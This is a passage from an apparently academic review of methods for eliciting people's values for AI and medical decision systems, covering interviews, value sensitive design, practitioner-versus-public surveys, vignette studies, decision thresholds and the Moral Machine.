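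*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers with those of language models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People chose to flip a coin at similar rates across the 14 questions, although nine involved patients who differed in only one respect, such as age or drinking. Those nine are hard to see as close calls between competing considerations. Some people may have flipped a coin because they thought age or drinking should not count at all, in which case the flip expressed a settled belief in equal treatment.

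The models hardly ever used the coin. After further training on 3,960 human decisions, smaller models started to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice. They had learned that people are sometimes undecided, but not in which cases. A record of coin flips without reasons may not contain enough information to identify those cases.

### Thinking aloud about kidneys

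Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about such choices. Interviewers asked them to imagine sitting on a hospital committee designing new rules for allocating kidneys. Two of the three comparisons were controversial pairs from the stability study, and they divided the participants again (14 to 6 and 12 to 8).

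Almost everyone said without prompting that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count, and these views seemed settled before the interview began. Other views changed during the interview, and four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a detail was relevant at all. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, then found during a hard comparison that they did, because they were a sign of how good the patient's life would be.

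Keswani and colleagues see this as people constructing preferences as they go. But the participant may have cared about quality of life all along and only just noticed that working hours were a clue to it. The participant would then be applying an existing basic value in a new way, as one would expect from Fischhoff's account of basic values.

Six participants were unsure of their decisions, and several wanted more information about the patients. When a choice was hard, many simplified it by ignoring small differences, counting points for each patient, or relying on a single detail. One participant, "in a spot of indecisiveness", decided by the number of years the patient would live. Most said giving each detail a weight was close to what they had been doing, but they could say only which details weighed more, not by how much. One gave waiting time more weight in one comparison than in another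 because the patients in the first were more alike in other ways. No fixed set of weights describes that person's choices, so an interviewer who insisted on exact weights would have received numbers the participant had not been using.

Some of the participants' answers also drew on information from the interviewers, who told them at the start that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Several participants then decided that waiting time mattered only once a patient had waited about that long. This was a reasonable use of the information, but they might have chosen a different cut-off, or none, if the interviewers had begun with a different fact.

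### Telling the two apart

If the engineer has a hidden value, her answers should stay much the same when the interviewer asks again a few weeks later. They should also agree across question formats, so that the threshold she chooses matches the number of false alarms she says she would accept. She should recognise the value, perhaps with relief, when someone puts it into words for her. If her view is unformed, her answers are more likely to change with the order of the questions, the wording or her mood that day.

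Each of these signs can mislead. Stable answers may come from remembering what she said last time, or from a simple rule, such as always choosing the lower threshold, that she adopted to get through the questions and wouldn't defend. Unstable answers may come from someone who has thought carefully and is indifferent between two options, as Boerstler and colleagues point out. Her choice may vary even though she consistently thinks either option will do. She may also have changed her mind for a good reason, such as meeting a patient in the meantime.

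Disagreement between formats is just as ambiguous. Someone can have a clear preference but be bad at expressing it as a number, like a student who really did prefer the safer bet. The format may also be wrong for the subject. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, argues that direct, emotionally neutral questions are a poor way to elicit ethical values about the environment. A nurse who has no answer to "How much do you value dignity, from 1 to 10?" may have a lot to say about how a colleague washed a patient. Agreement between formats is better evidence, but only if they differ enough not to share a bias. Two surveys that both mention missed cancers first may agree because of that order.

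Recognition is the easiest sign to produce by accident, since people in choice blindness experiments have accepted and defended the reverse of their own answers. An interviewer who tells the engineer "So what you really care about is not using patients as a means" is offering her a flattering description of herself. A better test is to give her several descriptions, including one she ought to reject, and ask what she would give up for the one she picks. If she accepts it only when she has to give up nothing, she may just like the wording.

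The signs are therefore more useful together. If the engineer gives the same answer a month later, in another format and with the questions in a different order, and can say which cases would change her mind, it is reasonable to treat her view as settled. If her answer changes every time, and she asks for more information or says she hasn't thought about it, her view probably isn't settled. Many people will fall in between, with a firm view about extreme thresholds and none about the middle range.

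### Finding a view or helping to form one

To discover a hidden value, the interviewer should interfere as little as possible, ask the engineer about many cases, look for a pattern in her answers, and then check that pattern with her. More argument or information could push her away from a view she already holds.

An engineer who has not yet formed a view needs help deliberating. *Measuring Labile Values* warns that the procedure itself may do much to shape the values of people in this position, and can push their judgements to extremes. An interviewer who says as little as possible is not being neutral in this case. If the engineer has only a vague idea of what a needless biopsy involves and is left to guess, her answer will depend on whatever she last read. She needs to know what happens to the people the software flags, hear the best case for a higher threshold and for a lower one, and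 have time to think.

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), proposed something similar for surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect a wetland or clean up a river. They wanted survey designers to work "not as archaeologists" but "as architects", helping people build a value they could defend. They recommended breaking a complex question into parts and combining people's judgements of them. The engineer would consider missed cancers, needless biopsies and waiting times separately, decide how much each matters relative to the others, and see which threshold her answers imply. If she finds that threshold unacceptable, she can revise the parts.

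The interviewer therefore helps to form the answer, because he chooses the parts, the facts and the order in which she meets them. Slovic reports that the philosopher MacLean raised a similar worry about doctors, who help to form a patient's preference when they explain the options. MacLean argued that doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient. An interviewer who works for the company selling the software has an interest in the answer, and the engineer may not notice if he spends ten minutes on missed cancers and two on biopsies.

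A team can limit this influence but not remove it. Someone who favours a different threshold can check the briefing before the engineer sees it, and a second interviewer can present the material in another order to some of her colleagues. If the two groups choose different thresholds, the difference shows how much the order matters, and the team should report a range instead of an average. It should also keep the briefing with the result, because a hospital that later questions the threshold will need to know what the engineers had heard when they chose it.

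If the team mistook an unformed view for a hidden one, it would record a number that came largely from its own question and present it to the hospital as what the engineers value. Neither the interviewer nor the engineers would feel responsible for the threshold, since they had only asked and answered a question. If the team admits that the view was unformed, someone has to decide where in the range to set the threshold and defend that decision to the patients it affects.

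## Abstract value words and the people who build AI

Even someone with settled views may have little to say when an interviewer asks "Which values matter to you?" Suppose a company is designing a system that detects when a nursing home resident has fallen and can't get up. A nurse at the home might answer "privacy, safety and dignity". Hardly anyone would disagree with her, but her answer wouldn't help the designers decide what to build. Yet she could say immediately whether a camera should be running in a resident's bedroom at three in the morning.

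### What a value word leaves open

The nurse's answer leaves out the situation. Pommeranz and colleagues use the term situated value for a value as it applies in a particular real situation. Their nursing home example comes from a project that one of them worked on. The designers had identified privacy as a value, so they planned to show carers and relatives a virtual model of the room instead of camera images. They had not considered the moral burden on relatives, who could check on the resident at any time and might feel they should. A resident who values privacy in general might give some of it up at night, when a fall could go unnoticed until morning.

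Priorities change between systems too. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the US public, online workers and AI practitioners about AI systems in four settings. When fairness conflicted with performance (roughly, useful and accurate results), respondents tended to put performance first for a clinic's diagnostic system and a film recommender, but fairness first for a bank's lending system and for advertising. A designer who applied a single ranking to all four settings would have gone against most respondents in two of them, whichever value came first.

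People can also agree on a word and mean different things by it. In the nursing home, a resident who asks for privacy may mean that staff should knock. Her daughter may mean that no recordings should leave the building, and the engineer may mean that the software should encrypt its data. All three would tick "privacy" on a form, but the engineer could encrypt the data without giving either of the others what they wanted. Jakesch and colleagues gave respondents a definition of each value, which reduces this problem but settles the meaning in advance. Their definition of privacy covers collecting little sensitive data, giving notice and asking for consent, but does not obviously cover knocking on a resident's door.

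### Value sensitive design and its lists

Value sensitive design, developed by Batya Friedman and colleagues, combines three kinds of investigation. In conceptual work, designers identify the stakeholders, the values at stake and possible conflicts between those values. In empirical work, they learn from stakeholders what they experience and prioritize. In technical work, they examine how features of a system support or hinder the values. Designers are supposed to go back and forth between the three, so that an interview can change the list of values and a prototype can prompt new interviews.

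The method comes with a list of 13 values: privacy, autonomy, trust, accountability, informed consent, freedom from bias, human welfare, property, identity, courtesy, calmness, care for the environment and universal usability, which means that everyone can use the system. Friedman and David Hendry acknowledge that the list is incomplete and intend it as a starting point.

Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche objected in *Values as Lived Experience* (2009) that starting from such a list can steer what researchers hear. Pommeranz and colleagues also worry that researchers who define the values early and rigidly may miss others that come up later. Suppose the daughter says she now lies awake watching the model of her mother's room on her phone. An interviewer with a list might record this under "privacy" or "trust" and so miss that the system has given her a new duty.

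The 37 AI projects in Cociancig and Heuer's review give this objection some support. Of these, 34 included conceptual work, but only one reported repeating any investigations, so a value that the researchers missed at the start had little chance of being added later. Autonomy came up in 17 projects and privacy in 15, while universal usability came up in none. Autonomy may simply be at stake more often, so this pattern doesn't prove that lists narrowed what researchers heard. Many projects also went beyond the 13 values, and some made them more specific, with terms such as "teen privacy" and "traffic safety".

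A list can remind people of something they care about but would have forgotten to mention, such as the environment. Interviewers can see what the list adds if they show it only after people have described their own situations.

### Six people and a week of photographs

Pommeranz and colleagues compared three ways of finding out what people value in their working lives. Their six participants, three women and three men aged 24 to 53, included an IT consultant, a senior manager, two part-time university employees with small children and a man who had recently started a business. For a week, the participants photographed whatever they considered important, taking at least five pictures at work and five in their free time. They uploaded these, along with any older pictures they wanted to add, to a website and tagged them with values. They were given no list or definition of values.

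The day before the interview, each person filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which psychologists developed to measure ten broad values such as security, achievement and hedonism. Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes surprises and wants an exciting life, and rate how similar each person is to them. The researchers waited until then because the questionnaire might have influenced which pictures people took. In the interview, participants explained their pictures. The researchers then listed the values that seemed most important to each person, based on how often they came up, in what context, and whether the person smiled or frowned.

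Most of the values the questionnaire identified also appeared in the tags and interviews. But to compare them, the researchers had to sort people's own words under the questionnaire's ten headings. They counted "fun" as hedonism, and "creativity", "freedom" and "work-life balance" as self-direction. Headings this broad made some agreement likely whatever people said.

The disagreements are more informative. According to the questionnaire, four of the six cared about universalism, a concern for the welfare of all people and of nature, but only one of them came near it in the interview, when he mentioned being tolerant towards his children. The senior manager talked about results, recognition and pride, but achievement was not among his important values in the questionnaire. One of the university employees talked about organisation, efficiency, health and challenge, none of which the questionnaire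 picked up. Power ranked fourth in the business owner's questionnaire, but nothing in his tags or interview reflected it.

No independent measure showed which method was right in these cases. The business owner may have had ideals that did not show in his daily life, as Pommeranz and colleagues suggest, or the week may have given him nothing relevant to photograph. A concern for all of humanity is hard to capture in a picture of an office. In Yun, Su and Wang's *AI and My Values* (2026), questionnaire scores also matched only moderately with the values a language model inferred from a month of chats with 20 members of the public.

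Four of the six participants found the questionnaire difficult. One said that the first sentence of a description often fitted her but the rest did not. Tagging was also hard, and two people gave up on single words and wrote whole sentences. But they all talked easily about what mattered to them at work, even when they couldn't connect it to a value. One woman described at length how people around her had impressed or annoyed her, without relating this to any value of her own. She was making moral judgements that a form with a space for "values" would not have recorded.

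The photographs also showed how differently people can see the same situation. The IT consultant tagged his commute with "frustration", but the senior manager photographed a traffic jam because it gave him a rare chance to be alone, listen to music and look at the sky. A researcher would probably not have guessed his reason from the picture alone.

Six people are enough to show that such differences occur, but too few to show how often the methods disagree or which method suits which kind of person. The participants were also describing their own lives, not a system they were building for others. Few of them mentioned trade-offs, though the consultant said he had accepted a less convenient journey for a job he enjoyed more. Photographs may therefore help a team learn what "safety" means to an engineer, but they are unlikely to show how many false alarms she would accept to avoid a missed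 cancer.

### From working at home to autonomy

An interviewer can get from a concrete preference to a value by asking "why" several times. Pommeranz and colleagues illustrate this with a woman who says that being allowed to work at home is important to her. Asked why, she says it lets her decide each day whether to travel to the office. Further questions reveal that she wants to govern herself, which the researchers connect to the value of autonomy, though she never uses that word.

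The team needs to keep the whole sequence of answers, because each is more general than the last and so fits more situations but gives less detail about any one of them. An employer who learned only that she valued autonomy might let her choose her own projects and still require her in the office every day. One that recorded only "working at home" might give her fixed days at home, which would not let her decide for herself.

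She might instead have said that home is quiet, or that she can collect her children from school, and the same preference would then have led to a different value. One established method for designing software requirements asks "why" to find the broader purpose behind a goal and "how" to find more specific goals that would achieve it. The interviewer could similarly check the value she named by asking about a specific arrangement, such as whether Mondays and Fridays at home would be good enough. If she says yes, deciding for herself may matter less to her than she said.

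If interviewers ask "why" too often, people may run out of reasons and go silent or make something up, as in the dumbfounding interviews. Interviewers also often take the last step themselves by suggesting the word "autonomy", and people may agree just to be polite.

In the cell project, an engineer who wants a higher threshold and a colleague who wants a lower one could both answer "safety" after a few such questions. If the interviewer wrote down only their last answers, the team would conclude that the two agreed.

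### How builders rank values

AI practitioners and the public prioritise different values, so a team building AI cannot assume that its own priorities match the public's. Jakesch and colleagues asked people to choose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems, and analysed answers from 516 members of the public, 607 online workers and 140 practitioners. Among the public, 76% chose safety and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners were less likely to choose safety and performance, and more likely to choose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity.

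For another question in the same survey, people rated the importance of one value at a time for a particular system. Practitioners rated most values, including fairness, lower than the public did, even after the researchers accounted for differences in age, politics and other characteristics. Practitioners therefore seem to care more about fairness than the public does when they have to choose between values, but less when they rate each one separately. Their ratings may be lower just because they are more reluctant to call anything "extremely important".

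Switching from a bank's lending system to a film recommender lowered the rating of fairness about three times as much as being a practitioner did. The practitioners were not a representative sample, since 156 of the original 175 had responded to an open call on Twitter. They were twice as likely as the public to call themselves liberal (52% against 26%), which explained about 27% of the difference in how the two groups valued fairness.

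More specific questions can reveal sharper disagreement. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025 on whether companies should be allowed to train AI on public data without the copyright holders' consent. Most people in both groups were against it, but 31% of practitioners were in favour, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin note a possible conflict of interest, since easier access to data could help practitioners' careers. A developer and a novelist could both put fairness first and still disagree completely about training without consent. The participants came mainly through university mailing lists, social media and survey exchanges, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

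Other research has found the two groups closer together. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), academic AI experts and the public rated how positively they saw 71 AI-related topics. Their average ratings were strongly correlated (0.855), though experts were more positive overall. The groups therefore put the topics in a similar order, but they could still differ widely on a few. The experts, as academics, may also never have set a threshold in a product.

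Builders may not think in terms of values. For *From Values to Frameworks*, Theodore Roberts and Bahram Zarrin interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents. They wrote the interview scenarios so that the 12 values from the earlier survey would conflict. In one, an agent that schedules field workers gives more jobs to those willing to work irregular hours, which turns out to favour men, younger people and those without children. Most participants rarely appealed to any of the 12 values, and many reasoned from the law, company policy or their business role instead. One software engineer compared AI with a note-taking program and asked whether the program would be to blame if someone used it to plan a robbery.

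This engineer may have had a value in mind, such as customers' freedom to decide for themselves. He may equally have been answering as an employee, since only the last question asked participants to set their jobs aside and think as global citizens. With 11 participants and one person interpreting their answers, the study can't show which explanation is better, but it suggests that an interviewer who listens only for value words will miss much of how builders justify decisions.

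### Knowledge spread across a team

Sometimes nobody on the team knows enough to make the judgement that an interviewer is looking for. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) gives the example of a developer who knows that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they ask for its deletion. The developer sees this as a trade-off between storage and speed. Someone else in the company knows what it has promised users about privacy, but doesn't know about the 72 hours. Neither notices that the company is breaking its promise, because each knows only one of the two facts.

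Gogoll argues that three things keep this knowledge from being brought together. It is spread across different jobs, and much of it is hard to put into words. Engineers also learn to describe their work in terms such as speed and reliability, and once such a description seems complete, they have no reason to look for another. Even if a developer notices a problem, colleagues may trust her on how the software works but discount her view of whether it is acceptable. Telling staff to report anything with ethical implications does not help much, because they would first have to know which details have them.

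The same could happen in the cell project. An engineer might know that the software skips blurred images without warning anyone, while a pathologist knows that most blurred images come from a rural clinic with an old scanner. If an interviewer asked each of them about fairness, both could sincerely answer that they know of no problem. They would probably see the problem within a minute if they went through the skipped images together.

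Gogoll's argument is theoretical. It draws on earlier studies of software teams but doesn't test how often each obstacle occurs, so the claim that no single remedy can work goes beyond the evidence. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) provides some support, based on interviews with 40 developers who often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. Experience may not solve the problem. Gogoll suggests that senior developers know more about users but are also more used to seeing every decision as technical, and presents this as a question for research.

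### Reasons for keeping quiet

Builders may also have a clear judgement and know their reasons but decide not to share them. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied this with 12 employees from three company teams and four members of an activist group. Each team played a card game about what could go wrong with various AI products. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players individually about how the game differed from discussions at work.

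Employees often described concerns as being in or out of "scope". Colleagues rarely called an out-of-scope concern wrong, but the team did not expect to act on it. One participant said that attempts to raise the climate impact of language models drew no interest because management had told people to use the models. Another would discuss privacy and fairness with her whole group, but would talk about the loss of jobs to AI with only some of them. During the game, a third mentioned surveillance software on employees' laptops and said she would not bring it up in front of managers.

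Status affected whether people trusted their own judgement. A woman without an engineering background said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong to her, "maybe I'm wrong". One of the activists expected to feel uncomfortable among AI developers because she knew less about the technology. But members of the one team that played with its manager said they could speak freely. All the teams had discussed AI ethics before, so people in teams that haven't may find it harder to speak.

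Technical vocabulary can exclude people in a similar way. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that standard tools such as model cards, which are short reports on how a model performs, give more weight to concerns that people can express in numbers than to lived experience. The hospital receptionist who phones healthy people to bring them back for biopsies hears how frightened they are. She has no figure for that fear to put beside the false positive rate, so she may decide that the meeting about the threshold is not for her.

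*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how common these difficulties are. It reports a survey of 217 software practitioners, not all of whom worked on AI. Of the 123 who said that their employer's software raised ethical issues, 61% felt that their opinions on such issues were valued, about a quarter could rarely or never intervene, and 19% rarely or never told senior colleagues what they thought. Women were more likely than men to feel valued, and Black practitioners more likely than white ones, the reverse of what the game interviews might suggest. But more than half of the sample were either white men from richer countries or Black women from poorer ones, so differences between countries or employers could explain these results.

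A finished product is poor evidence of what its builders valued, because even those who speak up may achieve little. Widder, Zhen and colleagues collected the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees for *It's about power* (2023), and found that insecure personal circumstances and company incentives limited what even fairly powerful engineers could do. In another survey, reported in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half of 421 developers said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

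Builders can hold back in research interviews too. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), some participants who promoted AI ethics inside companies were reluctant to let the researchers record or quote them, especially if they still worked in the industry. Others may have refused to take part, so published studies probably understate how much builders hold back.

### Cannot say, will not say, never asked

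Suppose the engineer on the cell project tells an interviewer that she has no concerns about the threshold. She may have a vague objection she can't put into words, or a precise one she keeps to herself because her manager chose the threshold. Or she may know about the blurred images, but nobody has asked her what the software does with them. The interviewer's notes would look the same in all three cases.

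*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) draws on two concepts from organisational research. Organisational silence means that employees keep a concern to themselves because raising it seems useless or risky. Ethical fading means that they stop noticing moral considerations. The practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described work cultures that put speed and measurable results ahead of sustained reflection, where fading seems likely. A promise of confidentiality would not bring back an engineer's faded concern, because the engineer is not hiding it.

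The evidence on builders is mostly about what they leave unsaid and questions that nobody asks. The evidence that people cannot report what influenced their judgements comes from experiments on dumbfounding, choice blindness and mistaken explanations, which mostly used students, passers-by and people recruited online. The surveys and interviews with builders did not check whether the reasons people gave had influenced their judgements. Builders may be just as prone to these errors, though they may do better on matters they deal with every day, such as error rates, as Nisbett and Wilson's theory would predict.

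A team can try different remedies and see which one changes the answer. If the engineer objects once she sees two designs side by side, she probably needed something concrete to react to. If she objects only in private, to someone outside the company, she was probably keeping quiet. To find out about the blurred images, the interviewer could ask her, with the pathologist present, what the software does with every kind of image it can't read. None of this is conclusive, because she may not trust the outsider either. An interviewer who can't keep her answers from her manager should tell her so before she starts, and should not take her silence as approval.

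## Vignettes and what judgements about cases reveal

An engineer who can't say how much she values patients' safety can usually still judge whether the software should flag a particular cell. Researchers therefore use vignettes, which are short descriptions of cases for participants to judge. They vary the details, collect many judgements and work out which details changed the judgements. Participants don't have to report what influenced them, so it matters less that such reports can be wrong. Sociologists have used the method for decades. *Psychological, situational and application-related determinants of the intention to self-test* (2017) cites a review of 106 vignette studies published between 1982 and 2006, 62 of which measured people's views on how things ought to be.

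### How a vignette study works

A factorial survey is the most systematic kind of vignette study. Researchers choose the features of a case that may matter, give each feature several levels, and combine the levels into cases for people to rate. Van Loon and Decancq (2022), in *Using a Factorial Survey to Estimate the Relative Importance of Well-Being Dimensions*, asked people aged 50 or over in Flanders to rate imaginary lives that differed in health, social relations, income, leisure, meaningful activities and religion. Each feature had four levels (income ranged from €1,500 to €5,000 a month), which makes 4,096 possible lives. An algorithm selected 50 sets of seven lives, and each of the 800 participants rated how much well-being each life in one set would bring.

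The algorithm chose sets in which the features varied independently. In real life, healthy people tend to have more money, so it is hard to tell whether someone is responding to health or wealth. In the survey's imaginary lives, illness was as common among rich people as among poor ones, so the researchers could separate the effects of health and wealth on the ratings.

They estimated the weight of each feature with a regression, a calculation that finds the weights that best predict the ratings. In simplified form:

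rating = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the life has a particular level of a feature, such as an income of €5,000, and 0 otherwise. The matching b is how many points that level adds compared with the lowest level. Moving from the lowest to the highest level made the most difference for health, income and social relations, and the least for religion. These weights depend on the range of levels, so income would have seemed unimportant if the incomes had run only from €1,500 to €1,600.

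For the cell project, a team could vary the risk that a cell is diseased, the patient's age, the danger of a biopsy and the length of the waiting list. Four levels of each would make 256 cases. The team would also have to check whether the effect of one feature depends on another. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes an online study in which clinicians decided whether to treat patients with HIV for tuberculosis. They were prepared to treat a stable hospital patient once the probability of tuberculosis reached about 80%, and an unstable one at about 3%, so an average of the two thresholds would have been wrong for both.

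### From verdicts to an exchange rate

A verdict about a risky case implies an exchange rate between false alarms and misses. Suppose a cell has a probability p of being diseased. Flagging it produces a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore the better choice when

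p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this kind of threshold into medicine. The harm of an error is the difference between the patient's outcome with the error and without it. The harm of a miss, for example, is how much worse off a diseased patient is without a flag than with one.

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If the engineer says that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. Conversely, a threshold of p implies that one miss is as bad as (1 − p)/p false alarms.

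| Threshold | Number of false alarms as bad as one miss |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 33% | 2 |
| 50% | 1 |

The common default of 0.5 therefore treats the two errors as equally bad. But the table applies only if the software's scores are accurate probabilities, meaning that about ten of every 100 cells scored 0.10 are diseased.

Suppose the team now shows the engineer a series of cells with different risks. She flags cells with a risk of 10% or more, but not those with a risk of 5%. Her verdicts imply that a miss is between 9 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm, although she had said it was twice as bad. The ratio implied by her verdicts is within the range that developers consider, and the one she stated is just below it. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) evaluates software that classifies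 breast cells, and concentrates on thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert or for further testing, which correspond to ratios from 19 down to about 2.3.

Choosing between finished products implies a ratio too. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (2024) compares two AI systems that look for diabetic eye disease. RetCAD had a false-positive rate of 5.2% and missed 10.6% of cases, while IDx-DR had a false-positive rate of 31.0% and missed 0.7%. If 100 of every 1,000 people screened have the disease, IDx-DR finds about ten more cases than RetCAD and raises about 232 more false alarms. A clinic that prefers IDx-DR on these grounds treats a miss as at least 23 times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody there has calculated the ratio.

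### When stated weights and verdicts disagree

Doctors' answers show similar discrepancies. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) worked with postgraduate students, most of them qualified doctors. One task was to decide when to give a patient the treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis, which takes longer than ordinary tuberculosis treatment and can be more toxic. Groups of students listed the harms of treating someone unnecessarily and of failing to treat someone who needed it. Each student then divided 100 points among the harms. The share of points given to the harms of unnecessary treatment is the threshold for treating, which was between 50% and 53% in the groups' final answers.

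Three of the groups also judged vignettes, and their verdicts implied a threshold of about 36%. When the students weighed the harms directly, they rated the two errors about equally bad, but their verdicts implied that failing to treat was nearly twice as bad. In another task, about isolating people who might have COVID-19 early in the pandemic, the threshold was 43% from weighing harms and 24% from vignettes.

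Jacobs and colleagues had no independent standard for judging which threshold was right, and they question whether a single true threshold exists. They suggest that group discussion may have reminded students of the principle "first do no harm", which would raise the threshold. Vignette answers may also just repeat what existing guidelines recommend.

Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues (2014) found a much larger gap in *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, for which they interviewed 242 physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. On a ten-point scale, the physicians typically rated the harm of failing to treat a sick patient at 9 and the harm of treating a healthy one at 3. This ratio of 3 to 1 implies a threshold of 25%. The physicians also estimated how often the disease and the treatment cause death or lasting illness,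 and these estimates imply a ratio of 33 to 1 and a threshold of 2.9%.

Part of this gap may come from the scale, which cannot record a ratio above ten when the lesser harm gets at least one point. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors may also feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they allow. The interviews offer little support for this explanation, since the physicians reported slightly more regret about a death from withholding treatment than about one from treating a healthy person.

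The engineer's two answers could differ for equally ordinary reasons. "Twice as bad" may have been a loose way of saying "much worse". She may treat a 10% risk as if it were higher, or flag doubtful cells because she is afraid of being blamed for a miss. The formula would then count her fear as extra harm to patients. She may also have imagined different errors each time. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (2013), a study of bowel screening, participants would accept on average 2,250 extra false positives to find one more cancer, but only six to find one more polyp. If the engineer was thinking of a slow-growing abnormality when she said "twice" and of an aggressive cancer when she judged the cells, both answers could be right.

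The verdicts therefore reveal a discrepancy, but they don't prove that 9 to 19 is her real ratio and that 2 is a mistake. Neither figure is itself her value, since the same concern for patients' safety could underlie both.

The team can show her what each answer would mean in practice. With a threshold of 33%, the software would ignore a cell with a 30% risk. With a threshold of 7%, it would flag cells that only just reach the threshold, and about 13 of these would be healthy for every diseased one. She may then want to revise one of her answers. Since people's verdicts on close cases can change from day to day, the team should repeat the cases between 5% and 10% before relying on her verdicts.

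### Describing behaviour without naming the value

Vignettes can also show which considerations people notice. Ineichen, Christen and Tanner (2017), in *Measuring value sensitivity in medicine*, developed a test of value sensitivity, by which they mean the ability to recognise that a situation involves particular values and to consider them important. The test covers 11 values in three groups:

- general moral values: responsibility, honesty, loyalty and respect
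- principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, justice, care and autonomy
- strategic values: performance, cost-efficiency and reputation

People tend to say that honesty matters when a question mentions it. The researchers therefore replaced the names of values with statements about behaviour. One statement for care was that a doctor or caregiver should help patients who cannot help themselves. They had 317 medical students and professionals check how well each statement represented its value. They also wrote 12 cases and kept the five in which moral and strategic considerations seemed evenly balanced.

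Participants read a case, which then disappears from the screen, and select any of the 11 statements they associate with it. The case then reappears, and they divide ten points among the statements they selected. The score for a group of values is the share of its statements that the person selected, multiplied by the share of all points those statements received. Someone who selected half of the statements about medical principles and gave them 60% of the points would score 0.30.

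The researchers tried the test on 37 nurses and 11 hospital managers. The nurses scored higher on medical principles (0.39 against 0.32) and the managers scored higher on strategic values (0.11 against 0.05), as the researchers had predicted. But most of the nurses were women and most of the managers were men, and scores differed between men and women in the same way, so the study can't separate the effect of job from that of gender. The scores for moral values and medical principles were also too inconsistent across items to be much use for assessing an individual (Cronbach's alphas of 0.51 and 0.47, where researchers usually want at least 0.7).

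The test measures what people notice and consider important, but not what they would give up for it. A manager who selects the statement about costs may think the hospital in the case is too worried about money. For the cell project, the method would be more useful for finding considerations the team has overlooked than for setting a threshold. Even without the value words, some statements are hard to disagree with, so people may still choose what sounds good.

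### The Moral Machine and its critics

The best-known use of cases in AI ethics is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. It asked people to choose between two outcomes for a self-driving car that could not avoid a fatal crash. The possible victims differed in number, age, sex and social status, among other things, and some were pets. Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann repeated part of the task with 34 people in *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* (2025). Like the original participants, these people favoured saving more people over fewer, people over pets, and pedestrians over passengers. The original participants also preferred to let the car stay in its lane, but this preference was not statistically significant in the small group.

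Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, object that the experiment's features were chosen without explanation and that participants couldn't add their own. People who disliked both outcomes still had to choose one. The choices are also hard to interpret. Someone may spare a child because they think children are less able to get out of the way, or because they think everyone deserves the chance to live a certain number of years, an idea known as "fair innings".

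They also complain that the Moral Machine compared features at random. This criticism is weaker, because random variation is how a factorial survey separates the effects of features. But random variation can't separate two reasons that both depend on the same feature, such as the child's age.

### Rating what is relevant

To learn the reasons, Gros and colleagues asked 100 people on a university campus to rate how relevant ten moral attributes were to a series of traffic scenarios, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). In one scenario, the brakes of an empty car fail as a cashier and a lawyer are crossing the road. Half the scenarios were matters of life and death, and half were ordinary driving. Participants explained their ratings and could add attributes of their own. The table gives each attribute's average rating in the scenario written to test it, or the highest average if there were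 several such scenarios.

| Attribute | Life-or-death scenarios | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Vulnerability of the person | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Person's responsibility for the danger | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Fair innings | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Deciding by lottery | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
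| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Damage to the car and obeying the law mattered more in ordinary driving, while physical and psychological harm mattered more when lives were at stake. A study limited to fatal crashes would therefore give a poor idea of what people want from a car in ordinary driving. About half the participants thought the list of attributes was incomplete, and their suggestions led the researchers to add environmental harm and energy efficiency. All the participants were under 35, so the ratings may not represent other people's views.

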